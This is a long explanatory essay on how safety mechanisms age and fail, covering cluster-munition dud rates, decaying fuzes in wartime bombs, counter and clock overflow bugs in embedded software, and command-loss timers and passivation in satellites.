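Some governments and manufacturers counted only armed duds, which they called "hazardous" or "dangerous". If testers drop 5,000 bomblets and 350 do not explode, the failure rate is 7%. If only 35 of those duds are armed, the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%, and the weapon meets the 1% limit on hazardous duds that Germany proposed in 2007. Israel Military Industries claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06% for the M85. In a letter to an Australian Senate committee, it compared this figure with what were evidently total failure rates for American bomblets.

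The argument for distinguishing unarmed duds from armed ones is that an unarmed bomblet's detonator is out of line with its striker, so a knock should not set it off. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expected to confirm this when it tested the unarmed duds from the 2006 firings. Its researchers put each dud in a cement mixer for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 M85s, 18 exploded, as did 14 of 40 bomblets of a German type, because the shaking had moved the slide and completed the arming sequence. In a separate test with harmless copies, a single light hammer blow sometimes armed an M85.

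About four in five of the M85s survived the mixer, and the experiment did not include armed duds for comparison. It is still reasonable to think that an armed dud is more dangerous to touch. But a count that treats unarmed duds as harmless is wrong, and the error could endanger a child who finds one or a scrap dealer who throws one into a truck. The result also weakens the American argument about Kuwait, which relied on broken mines being harmless if they had never activated, although those mines have a different fuze design and nobody tested them in a mixer.

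### What the device was worth

The best argument for self-destruct devices is that the M85, which has one, failed less often than bomblets without one. The office that coordinated clearance in southern Lebanon estimated that Israel had fired some four million bomblets and that about a quarter had failed, leaving perhaps a million duds. If Israel had fired only M85s and a tenth had failed, there would have been 400,000. A government that intends to use cluster munitions anyway would reduce the danger considerably by choosing the M85.

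It is less clear that the self-destruct device caused the low failure rate. The M85 was also newer and better made than many of the other bomblets, and King and colleagues could not separate the effects of age and quality from that of the device. Their Norwegian figures suggest that the device contributed little on hard ground. Without it, 26 more bomblets would have failed in the 2006 trial, and the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. That is still well below the 3 to 14% that Human Rights Watch reports from tests of the M42 and M46. Israel also fired a bomblet with the same body as the M85 but no self-destruct device. It would have made a better comparison, but the researchers calculated failure rates only for the M85.

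The device also has drawbacks. Disposal experts can make some older armed bomblets safe by pushing the slide back in, but the M85's mechanism locks the slide in place. King and colleagues also cite Human Rights Watch's observation that British forces in Iraq used the M85 with less care because they had been promised a low failure rate. Firing twice as many bomblets would cancel the benefit of making each one half as dangerous.

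During negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, completed in 2008, Britain proposed that a self-destruct device be enough to exempt a weapon. The final treaty bans cluster munitions and exempts a weapon only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms and able to detect and engage a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out.

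The M85 meets none of these conditions. The last two require a timer combined with a battery, as in American mines. The limit on the number of submunitions is useful even if both mechanisms fail more often than tests predict, because at a 10% failure rate nine submunitions leave about one dud, while a rocket with 644 leaves about 64.

The question has come up again because Lithuania has left the convention, citing improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms in newer weapons. In September 2025 Norwegian People's Aid re-released its Lebanon study, *M85* (2007), with a notice by its secretary general, Raymond Johansen. He rejected Lithuania's argument, writing that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changed the study's conclusions. The charity clears these weapons and campaigns against them, and Johansen cited no field counts for newer designs. But the governments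 that rely on such designs are making the stronger claim, and the M85's history is a good reason to ask them for results from real use.

### Bombs with a decaying restraint

The M85s in Lebanon had been on the ground for about a year when the researchers counted them. In Oranienburg, a town north of Berlin, bombs from 1945 are still in the ground, and some have become more likely to explode.

On 15 March 1945, more than 600 American aircraft dropped almost 5,000 large bombs on the town's rail yards, factories and nearby streets. Most bombs of the time exploded on impact, but nearly all of these had chemical long-delay fuzes, meant to set them off hours or days later and prolong the disruption. American guidelines recommended such fuzes for no more than 10% of the bombs in a raid. Smithsonian magazine's *There Are Still Thousands of Tons of Unexploded Bombs in Germany* (2016) reports that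 nobody has explained why this raid was an exception.

The fuze sat in the bomb's tail and held a glass capsule of acetone above a stack of thin celluloid discs. The discs held back a spring-loaded firing pin. As the bomb fell, a small propeller turned a crank that broke the glass. The bomb was supposed to come to rest nose down, so that the acetone dripped onto the discs and dissolved them. When the last disc gave way, the spring drove the pin into the detonator. The number of discs and the strength of the acetone set the delay.

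In Oranienburg, many bombs went through soft soil, bounced off a layer of gravel and came to rest pointing upwards, so the acetone drained away from the discs. These bombs all failed for the same reason, and hundreds of duds accumulated in one town as a result. In 2008, Wolfgang Spyra of the Brandenburg University of Technology estimated that 326 remained.

The discs have been decaying even without the acetone. National Geographic (2013) attributes the loss of many old celluloid films to the same decay. As the discs become brittle, a smaller shock can break them, and eventually they may give way with no shock at all. A mine's battery also wears out, but this is a passive safeguard because the mine needs the battery's energy to fire. The disc holds back a spring that already has the energy to fire the bomb, so the disc's decay can slowly lead to detonation.

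Five bombs exploded by themselves in Oranienburg between the late 1970s and 2013, and Spyra put the figure for all of Germany at one or two a year. DW's *WWII bomb self-detonates in German field* reports that the authorities blamed a decomposed detonator for one such explosion near Limburg. In Göttingen in 2010, a bomb with a decayed fuze of this type killed three disposal technicians who had dug it out but were not touching it. These events are too few to show that the rate is rising. If about 400 such bombs were in the ground at Oranienburg over those 35 years, five explosions amount to one for every 2,800 bomb-years. The evidence that age makes the fuzes more dangerous comes mainly from knowledge of the material and from the condition of recovered fuzes.

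Brittle discs can also make it unsafe for disposal teams to unscrew the fuze. In 2013, the city found a 1,000-pound bomb beside Paule Dietrich's wooden house. The team could not defuse it and had to blow it up where it was. The explosion destroyed the house and left a crater about 18 metres across.

### Explosives that do not fade

A fuze can set off a munition only if the explosive is still live. In *Increased impact sensitivity in ageing high explosives*, Novik and Christensen (2024) tested whether 80 years had made Amatol inert. Amatol is a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate that armies used widely in both world wars. Novik took samples from five German munitions that members of the public had found in Finnmark, in the far north of Norway.

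The researchers dropped a weight onto a pinch of explosive to see whether it reacted. They made the next drop from slightly lower if it did and slightly higher if it didn't. After 30 to 70 drops, they could usually estimate the impact energy at which a reaction is as likely as not. A lower figure means a more sensitive explosive. The accepted value for Amatol is about 30 joules, the energy of a five-kilogram weight falling 61 centimetres. To check the equipment, they first tested new TNT and got 29.8 joules.

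| Source of the Amatol | Energy for a 50% chance of reaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell from a lake, as found (22% water) | above 98 J | not calculable |
| Same sample after drying | 11.0 J | 8.3–13.1 J |
| Aerial bomb without fuze | 7.5 J | 3.5–9.3 J |
| Artillery shell with fuze | 31.6 J | 28.7–35.9 J |
| Mortar shell with fuze | 13.5 J | 4.9–19.1 J |
| Second mortar shell with fuze | 15.4 J | 12.1–19.1 J |

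Once dry, four of the five samples were two to four times as sensitive as the accepted value, and the fifth was normal. The sample from the lake reacted only once in ten drops at the machine's maximum energy while wet, but was among the more sensitive after drying. A shell that is fairly safe at the bottom of a lake could therefore become dangerous if someone takes it out and leaves it to dry in a shed.

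The study is weaker evidence about ageing than its title suggests. Novik and Christensen compared old Amatol with a reference value, and nobody had measured these five fillings in the 1940s. Impurities from wartime production can also make Amatol more sensitive, so some of the difference may have been there from the start. Moisture and contact with metals such as copper are other possible causes, and the researchers could not tell which was responsible. The samples were few, all German and all from one cold region. They do show that a disposal team cannot rely on the textbook value, which is more useful for the team to know than the cause. All of these munitions had been judged safe to move on the basis of that value.

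### Who knows where the bombs are, and who pays

Since neither the fuzes nor the explosives become reliably safe, people have to find and remove the bombs. In Germany, the best records of where to look come from the air forces that dropped them. Allied pilots photographed targets before and after raids, and a small round hole in a line of large craters can mark a bomb that did not explode. German disposal teams got access to 5.5 million of these photographs only in the 1980s. Until then, they mostly found bombs one at a time, often during building work.

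The geographer Hans-Georg Carls later found more film in American archives, together with the pilots' maps of where they had taken each series of pictures. Without those maps the photographs were almost useless, because nobody could tell what ground they showed. Even good photographs don't show bombs that fell in the shadow of a house or a tree. Smithsonian magazine reports that after the war nobody kept consistent records of where teams had already made bombs safe. MOZ's *Bombe in Oranienburg* (2026) reports that in 2026 Oranienburg was searching a street for bombs again, which annoyed residents who had paid for its rebuilding years earlier and thought it was clear.

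The disposal service in the state of Lower Saxony, Kampfmittelbeseitigungsdienst Niedersachsen (2025), received 5,292 requests to check wartime photographs in 2025. It recorded finds of 231 tonnes of munitions that year, up from 93 tonnes in 2016. Registered clearance sites rose from 864 to 2,719 over the same period, so the increase in tonnage probably reflects more searching.

Between October 1991 and November 2024, teams found 233 high-explosive bombs in Oranienburg, a town in the German state of Brandenburg. Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Kabinett legt Evaluationsbericht vor* (2025) reports that about 55% had dangerous fuzes. Teams defused 109 bombs and blew up 34 where they lay. The state has tried searching the town's built-up areas systematically, instead of waiting for somebody to build there, and wants to continue. In June 2026, experts had to blow up another bomb near the town because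 they could not defuse it, according to Die Zeit's *Fund bei Oranienburg* (2026).

The cost falls mostly on the people who now live on the land. Brandenburg spent 13 million euros on clearance in the first eleven months of 2021 (Niederlausitz aktuell, 2022). When a bomb has to be blown up, German authorities pay for the operation and household insurance covers damage to buildings, according to Allianz's *A major danger even 70 years later*. Dietrich found the public share small because the federal government had to pay only for damage by German-made munitions, and his bomb was American. For recent wars, a United Nations protocol on explosive remnants requires the side that used the weapons to help with the clean-up, but Israel had not ratified it when Human Rights Watch examined the war in Lebanon.

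Brandenburg has a permanent disposal service, wartime photographs and annual government funding. In eleven months of 2021, it removed 522 hectares from its list of suspect land. About 580,000 hectares were still on the list in 2025, and removing them at that pace would take roughly a thousand years.

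## Embedded software that failed with age

The fuzes at Oranienburg became more dangerous because a material in them decayed. Software does not physically decay, but it can fail with age when an assumption behind it stops being true, even though nobody has changed the code. For example, a programmer may assume that operators will restart a machine every few hours, or that a counter will never reach its highest value. Since every copy shares the assumption, many machines can fail in the same second. The risk is greatest in embedded software, the programs inside equipment such as radars, generators and fuel gauges, because owners often keep such equipment for decades.

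### A Patriot radar that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air defence unit that protected Dhahran's air base did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the unit's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only a small area around that point, the "range gate". The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds in registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds per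 count. In 100 hours the clock made 3.6 million counts, which put the time out by about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot missile battery had run for about 20 hours, its range gate, the area where the radar looked for a target, had shifted by half its size, and the radar could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to intercept a Scud in February 1991.

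The Patriot's designers built it for Europe, to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it after a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The army was using the computer outside its operating limits, though nothing in it had worn out.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual, but they released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then,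 crews could have avoided the problem by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

This system had an active support team, which updated its software six times during the conflict. Each update required shutting the system down for at least an hour or two, which also reset its clock. Regular updates are likely to bring regular restarts, so an error that grows with running time may stay hidden while the maker is in business and appear only after the updates stop.

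### Four generators with the same counter

In 2015 Boeing found a similar fault in its 787 airliner during laboratory testing. The aircraft has four main generator control units, one for each generator on its engines. After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in each unit overflows, or passes the highest number it can hold, and the unit enters a failsafe mode. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an emergency directive in the Federal Register (2015) that if all four units had started at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight. The crew could then lose control.

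The directive does not give the counter's size, but the units very probably counted hundredths of a second with 31 bits for the number, since such a counter would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.6 days.

The hazard was the failsafe mode, which shut down a unit when its software failed. This is sensible for a single unit, because the other three generators can supply the aircraft, but dangerous when a common-cause failure shuts down all four units together. Starting the units on different days would have kept them from failing together, though each would still have had the fault.

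The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, a job it priced at one hour's labour, or $85. An airline could miss one restart and still be in time if it did the next on day 240. A machine in unsupported deployment can't rely on this fix because it has nobody to restart it.

### Week numbers that return to zero

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and the number of seconds since that week began. The main civil signal has ten bits for the week, enough for 1,024 values, so the number returns to zero after just under 20 years. The count began in January 1980 and restarted in August 1999 and on 6 April 2019. Week 5 could therefore be in 1980, 1999 or 2019, and the receiver's software has to determine the year some other way.

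*GPS Week Number Rollover*, a page on the US government's GPS website, says that some equipment became faulty several months before or after the rollover. This can happen when a receiver counts its 1,024 weeks from a date in its own software instead of from the official start. The page also warned that a bug in older timekeeping software could set computers back 1,024 weeks, from October 2021 to March 2002.

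A New York City wireless network carried data for the police, fire and other city departments. Its radio nodes needed precise time from GPS to work together. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), a review for the city, reports that the nodes lost their connection to the satellites on 6 April but kept working with stored time and position data. As this data expired, the nodes lost synchronisation and went down one by one during the night. The outage affected about ten city agencies, and the police lost some of their licence-plate readers, according to StateScoop's *NYC works to reboot wireless network after GPS update crashed it*. The city did not fully restore the network until 17 April.

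The stored data gave the network's staff a few hours, which helps only if someone can make the repair in that time. The city had planned 400 sites for the network.

### The limit in 2038

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older systems keep this number in 32 bits, one of which is for the sign, so it can go no higher than 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038 at 03:14:07 UTC, and one second later these systems will read the date as 13 December 1901. The 787's counter probably had the same limit, but a count in seconds takes 68 years to reach it instead of 248 days.

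The solution is to store the time in 64 bits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. Developers of new software have made good progress on this. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, completed the change in its 2025 release for every type of processor except one, which it keeps mainly for old programs. *The future of 32-bit support in the kernel* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a talk by Arnd Bergmann, who oversees support for different processors in Linux. Bergmann said 32-bit systems were obsolete for new products and worth working on only to support existing hardware and software. But his slides, *32-bit Linux in 2025 and beyond*, still listed 2038-compatible software outside the Linux kernel among the remaining difficulties.

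Much less is known about equipment already in use. In January 2026, Pedro Umbelino's *Forward to the Past* reported counts of devices reachable over the internet. Of about 200,000 time servers that returned enough information to check, almost 60% ran 32-bit operating systems. Umbelino also found around 500,000 devices with Boa, a small web server for embedded equipment that nobody has officially maintained since 2005. Boa's developers had warned about 2038 on their website in 1999.

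These counts are rough evidence of how many devices will fail. Some 32-bit systems are safe, such as Debian's versions for 32-bit ARM processors, which now use 64-bit time, and a 64-bit system can still run an old program that is unsafe. The time servers counted were only about a seventh of those Umbelino sampled and may not be typical. The scans also missed every device that is not on the internet, and most devices may not be.

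Umbelino reported the fault in a Veeder-Root device that monitors fuel tanks, for example at petrol stations. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025), the jump to 1901 prevents users from logging in and disrupts the device's timers and part of its leak detection. So the failure also locks out the people who would have to correct it. When the advisory came out in October 2025, Veeder-Root had promised a fix but had not released one. Dover Fueling Solutions had already released an update for a similar fault in its gauges.

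Programs that calculate future dates can fail before January 2038. The Network Time Protocol, which computers use to set their clocks over the internet, has its own rollover on 7 February 2036, according to SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem*. GPS week numbers return to zero again in November 2038. A machine that runs from 2026 to 2056 will have to get through all three dates in less than three years. Umbelino and fellow researcher Trey Darley told a security conference that owners are unlikely to replace or update every vulnerable system in time. They recommend finding the most critical systems first and making contingency plans for those that nobody can update.

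### Why old equipment stays unpatched

To correct an old program, developers usually need its source code and the tools to compile it for the device. GNU's developer guide *Avoiding the year 2038 problem* describes a fix for older 32-bit Linux systems that requires recompiling the program with a recent enough system library. If the supplier has closed and its code is lost, nobody can recompile the program. Even with the code, recompiling can go wrong. Debian tells developers of third-party software for its 32-bit ARM versions to rebuild it and check for "possibly silent data loss".

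Safety approvals add time and cost to software fixes. Boeing first published instructions for installing corrected generator software in December 2015. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) made the installation compulsory by November 2019, four and a half years after the first directive. The update took about five hours of labour per aircraft, but some aircraft first needed two other updates, which could take another 16 hours. Any later version of the software also needs formal approval. Boeing offered the software for free, but only for eight years from the first instructions.

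Replacing equipment can be even slower. Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 fuel gauges would take three to six years and cost roughly $1 billion to $1.8 billion. Each replacement requires permits, tank downtime, calibration, a leak test and an official inspection, and the supply of qualified technicians is limited.

Owners may also not know that their device has a fault. Companies usually learn of a flaw privately from researchers, work out which products it affects and publish a fix. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* reports that a team at a US university found this process may miss millions of devices.

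Corrected software for the GPS receivers in New York's wireless network was on sale before the rollover, and the Department of Homeland Security had published a warning a year earlier. But the receivers did not get the update. Technicians would have had to visit every site to install it, and the contractor, Northrop Grumman, did not raise this with the city.

Gartner named the network's slow retirement as a fundamental cause of the outage. The network cost more than $40 million a year to run and needed upgrades costing hundreds of millions, so the city had decided to move its agencies to commercial networks. In January 2016 it asked them to leave by June 2019. By the time of the outage, it expected the last agencies to leave a year after that deadline. Gartner completed its review within two weeks of the repair, mostly from interviews, but its explanation is convincing. Owners have good reason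 not to spend money on equipment they are about to retire, and retirement can take years while people still depend on the equipment.

### What an expiry date needs from a clock

A designer who wants a machine to stop after 30 years could store a date in it and have it check its clock every morning. This is an active mechanism, and a faulty clock can defeat it.

Suppose a machine is set to shut down on 1 January 2057. A 32-bit clock would jump from January 2038 to December 1901, take more than a century to return to 2038, and then jump again, so it would never reach 2057. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* points out that some systems may jump to 1970 instead. A clock that loses power may also restart from 1970 or from its date of manufacture, and each reset would delay the shutdown by years.

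Someone can also change the time on purpose. Umbelino crashed devices in a laboratory by falsifying GPS and internet time. CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025) confirms that an attacker can trigger the fault in those gauges by changing the clock, though the agency knew of no such attacks. If a machine has an expiry date, setting its clock back keeps it running past that date, and setting it forward stops it early. A false GPS signal could stop every machine within range at once. Such a shutdown would be harmless for mines but could be disastrous for pumps that protect a town from flooding.

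Ordinary drift matters much less. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 seconds in every million would be off by about five hours after 30 years. The Patriot's error, roughly one part in a million, would amount to 15 minutes. Both errors are trivial for an expiry date, which could be off by weeks without much harm. The designer has to worry instead about a clock that stops, restarts or jumps.

Three kinds of clock are available, and each has a different weakness over 30 years:

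| Clock | Advantage | Main risks over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time counter | Needs no outside signal | Overflow; lost or missing time when the power is off |
| Satellite time | Finds the date again after a power cut | False signals; lost reception; at least one week-number rollover |
| Battery-backed clock | Keeps the date during a power cut | Flat battery, then a reset at the next power cut |

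An elapsed-time counter is the easiest of these to make last. Thirty years is about 263,000 hours, and a 32-bit counter can hold more than four billion, so it won't overflow if it counts hours instead of hundredths of a second. The counter has to save its value in permanent memory. Saving once a day takes about 11,000 writes in 30 years, but a machine that is switched off every night may never reach its first save. Adding a full day at every start solves this, but it makes the machine expire early if it restarts often. The counter also misses time in storage, so a robot left in a shed for 20 years would still have most of its permitted life left, although the world around it had changed. Satellites have a related safeguard, the command-loss timer, which counts from the last contact with an operator.

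After years in storage, a device can get the correct date from satellites only if its receiver works, the signal is genuine and its software handles date rollover correctly. A battery-backed clock can also keep the date during storage until its battery runs out. A typical coin cell holds about 220 milliamp-hours, enough in theory to run a clock that draws one microamp for 25 years, but it lasts less in practice because it also self-discharges. A dead cell can go unnoticed until the main power next fails.

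Combining two clocks helps if they fail for different reasons. A machine could also store the latest date its clock has reported and treat any earlier date as a sign that the clock has failed. If the machine is safe when off, it should then stop. But a single false date far in the future would stop it for good unless the owner had a secure way to correct it. If people depend on the machine, stopping whenever the clock is in doubt repeats the 787's problem, since one bad signal could shut down every unit at once.

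A working clock affects a device only in the ways its designers chose. Certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 to check the software that starts a Windows computer began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a computer without the new certificates still starts and runs normally, but can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process. This is reasonable for owners, who would not want to lose a working computer because they missed an update. But it is a poor model for ageing machines, which should lose other functions before they lose protection.

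## Satellites that lost their controllers

The command-loss timer on many spacecraft acts only if contact with the operators stops, whereas an expiry date stops a machine on a fixed day even if somebody is still looking after it. Nobody can visit a distant probe to find out why it has stopped responding, so it has to carry instructions for that situation from launch.

### A timer that counts silence

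A command-loss timer measures the time since a spacecraft last received a command from the ground. If the timer reaches a preset limit, the onboard computer responds as if the spacecraft can no longer receive commands and starts a stored routine, which doesn't have to shut anything down.

On the two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, the routine tries to restore contact. It puts the craft into a low-power mode and switches between alternative pieces of hardware that could be causing the problem, pausing between changes so that controllers can try again (Matsumoto, 2016, *Voyager Interstellar Mission*). If the craft can't receive commands at all, a separate program, which neither probe had needed by 2016, continues the mission with fewer activities. That year, engineers planned to give the program a list of dates for turning off heaters and instruments one by one as the power supply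 weakened.

The Voyager team set the timer to six weeks. It tries to send a reset every week, but this takes a 70-metre antenna, which isn't always available, and usually no antenna is free to confirm that the reset arrived. The six-week limit allows for several missed or failed attempts in a row and gives a small team time to respond. The staff had shrunk from about 50 to 12, and by 2017 a signal to Voyager 1 and its reply would take almost 39 hours. But a probe with a broken receiver may wait six weeks before it tries another part. This delay matters little for a probe in deep space, but a dangerous machine with the same timer could run unsupervised for six weeks.

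A shorter limit makes false alarms more likely. If the fault were in an antenna on Earth, the routine would switch a healthy probe away from working hardware. Such switching has become riskier as Voyager 2 has aged. The probe no longer has a spare receiver, and since 1998 a faulty relay circuit has occasionally issued extra power commands. The first time, an extra command turned off part of the radio transmitter and cut off all contact for two and a half days. Engineers have since modified the command-loss routine to reduce the risk of setting off this fault.

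Other automatic safeguards can act when controllers don't expect it. In October 2024 controllers believed Voyager 1 had enough power to turn on a heater and told it to do so. According to NASA, the probe's fault protection then appears to have shut off a transmitter. Space Explored's *Voyager 1 moved to backup comms it hasnt used in over 40 years* (2024) reports that the team noticed only two days later, when an expected signal didn't arrive, and regained contact on 24 October.

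Fault protection of this kind turns off whatever the craft can do without and waits for instructions, which makes sense only if someone will send them. Voyager's engineers had already changed a similar routine for computer errors, which originally left the craft idle until controllers stepped in. In 1995 they wrote an addition that restarts some critical functions automatically. Voyager 1 first needed it in 2014, and it worked.

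### Galaxy 15 and its open microphone

Galaxy 15 was a television satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 35,900 kilometres above the equator, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands from its owner, Intelsat, and stopped reporting on its own condition, but its communications equipment stayed on. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an open microphone, because it rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band as it drifted past satellites that used the same band. Its functions failed in the wrong order, because a satellite should stop transmitting once it can no longer receive commands.

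Weeden names an electrostatic discharge as the cause. Intelsat blamed the firmware that handled commands, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. Both may be right, since a discharge can disrupt electronics in a way their software can't recover from.

An attempt to shut down Galaxy 15 failed. *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*, a Space.com report, warned of potentially severe interference with a neighbouring satellite, AMC-11, over two weeks starting about 23 May. Intelsat, three other satellite operators and the manufacturer formed a team to plan around the drifting satellite. Between May and December, other satellites made 15 manoeuvres because of it.

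Meanwhile, the engineers waited for Galaxy 15 to run out of power. A satellite of this type turns itself by speeding up or slowing down heavy wheels inside it, and eventually the wheels can't absorb any more momentum. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) reports that the engineers expected the satellite then to lose its lock on the Earth, so that its solar panels would no longer point at the sun and its battery would drain. They first predicted that this would happen in August. The satellite lost its orientation only in mid-December, and its battery ran flat on 23 December, 262 days after the fault and roughly twice as long as they had expected. A flat battery is a passive safeguard, but here it was delayed because it could act only after the satellite's pointing system had failed, and that system lasted longer than predicted.

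By then Galaxy 15 had passed more than a dozen working satellites. Clark reports that their operators noticed no significant disruptions. Weeden records one brief outage on 6 December, when interference interrupted weather data being sent to the US National Weather Service. The damage was small largely because several companies had staff available to keep moving their satellites and signals out of the way.

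The loss of power reset the command unit, and Galaxy 15 began to accept commands again. According to Intelsat's statement in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*, this reset was part of the design. Controllers put the satellite into a safe mode and planned to load new software. If Intelsat had gone out of business that summer, the reset would still have made the satellite accept commands, but nobody would have been there to send them.

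A command-loss timer could have prevented most of this. With a six-week delay, like Voyager's, it would have turned off Galaxy 15's transmitters on 17 May, about six days before the expected interference with AMC-11. The timer would have needed its own circuit, because a timer inside the faulty command unit might have failed too. It could have left the receiver on so that Intelsat could still recover the satellite.

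### A satellite that came back after 21 years

Galaxy 15's transmissions stopped when its battery ran flat, but a satellite with a dead battery can sometimes transmit again. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, a 29-kilogram satellite that radio amateurs built to relay their signals, reached orbit in November 1974. *AMSAT-OSCAR-7* (King, Wiesenmeyer and Wiesenmeyer, 2024) recounts its history. Jan King managed the project and built some of the electronics.

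The battery was a used test unit from a NASA mission to the moon. It lasted six and a half years, longer than most of the experts had expected the whole satellite to last. In mid-1981, its cells short-circuited one after another, and current from the solar panels flowed through the battery instead of to the radios. The satellite went silent, and its builders moved on to other projects.

In June 2002, a British radio amateur who had often used the satellite heard Morse code on its old frequency and phoned one of its builders to ask whether there was a new one in orbit. The builders concluded that one of the shorted cells had failed again and become an open circuit, so that no current could flow through the battery and the solar panels powered the radios directly. This would explain why the satellite works in sunlight and goes dead in the Earth's shadow. But nickel-cadmium cells don't normally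 fail this way, and nobody has explained why this one did.

The revived satellite no longer behaves as designed. Each time it leaves the Earth's shadow, its control circuits start in a random state that determines which transmitters turn on. The circuit that detects low battery voltage no longer has a battery to check. This behavior isn't dangerous in a small radio relay, but it would be in a robot mower that chose its mode at random every sunrise.

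The original equipment for sending commands was gone, so a volunteer regained control by recreating its control tones in software. On 11 July 2002 the satellite obeyed a command to change the speed of its Morse code. Jan King and colleagues report that hundreds of amateurs were still using the satellite in 2024, and think it could outlive everyone who designed it.

LES-1, an experimental military communications satellite from 1965, stopped transmitting in 1967 and wasn't heard again until radio amateurs picked up its signal in 2012, an even longer silence than AMSAT-OSCAR 7's. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built the satellite, doesn't know for certain what happened, but its *Satellite signals after 45 years radio silence* suggests that ageing batteries or circuits may have caused a short that let solar power reach the transmitter directly. If that is right, LES-1 was revived by the same kind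 of fault that had silenced AMSAT-OSCAR 7, so a designer can't count on such failures to keep a machine off.

A mine's self-deactivation lasts because nothing recharges the battery. Voyager will also go silent for good, because its electricity comes from the heat of decaying radioactive material. In 2016 Voyager 1 had 252 watts and was losing about four a year. It needed about 200 watts even without any instruments, so it would have enough power until roughly 2029. A machine with solar panels has no such limit. The panels can power it again after its battery runs down, so to make it stay off, a designer has to disconnect them from everything they could power. The machine should also start in a harmless mode whenever power returns, in case the disconnection fails.

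A timer can shut off a satellite that cannot receive commands. INTASAT, a small Spanish satellite launched on the same rocket as AMSAT-OSCAR 7, had no command receiver, but its two-year timer shut it off as intended.

### Removing the energy

Passivation is the deliberate removal of a spacecraft's stored energy. Operators burn or vent the leftover fuel, release pressurised gas, drain the battery and stop the solar panels from charging it again. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) says the aim is to leave no fuel or battery charge that could cause an explosion. As a side benefit, passivation also stops the radio from transmitting.

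Explosions in orbit are common enough to justify this. ESA (2026) counts an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, but only 1.5 a year when it accounts for how long the fragments stay in orbit. Break-ups other than collisions are still the main source of debris, though most of them do not involve batteries. Álvarez (2024), in *Electrical Passivation Needs for Zero Debris*, attributes at least two break-ups in ten years to batteries. He says that no lithium-ion battery had yet exploded in orbit, though ground tests confirmed that one could.

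To passivate its electrical system, a satellite first disconnects its solar panels from its battery, or short-circuits the panels so they can't supply power. It then drains the battery through a discharge circuit or its ordinary equipment. Some designs do less. *Electrical Passivation* (Briot and Samaniego, 2016) describes one for ESA missions, including the forest-monitoring satellite Biomass, that permanently disconnects the battery but leaves the panels generating power. This should keep the battery from overcharging, but AMSAT-OSCAR 7 restarted in roughly the same condition. Whether a modern satellite would restart depends on whether its electronics can run without a battery.

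Many engineers worry more about a satellite that passivates itself by mistake. Álvarez explains that the power system has to keep working after any single failure and recover by itself from a complete loss of power. Passivation has to defeat these protections, so an accidental trigger could end a healthy mission. One remedy is to require several steps to start passivation. RUAG Space's *Evolution of Concept for Passivation of Spacecraft Power Subsystem* (2021) describes relays wired so that no single command can activate them.

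Briot and Samaniego, who presented the view of the manufacturer Airbus, proposed numbers for this balance. They wanted a 99.99% chance that passivation would not happen by accident during the mission, a 99% chance that it would work when needed, and a 95% chance that the satellite would then stay off for at least 25 years. If the last two chances are independent, about 94 satellites in 100 would shut down and stay off. Briot and Samaniego accepted a risk of failed passivation 100 times as high as the risk of early passivation. This suits the owner, who would lose a working satellite to an early shutdown but would bear only part of the damage if a dead one exploded. The same ratio would be hard to defend for a machine that endangers the people around it.

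ESA requires at least a 90% chance of successful passivation. The minimum rises to 95% in geosynchronous orbit and in low orbits where a satellite would take more than 25 years to come down. In 2024 ESA had no requirement for how reliably a satellite must stay passivated. Álvarez expected one to follow and thought that meeting it might take a mechanical or chemical device, because electronics may not last long enough.

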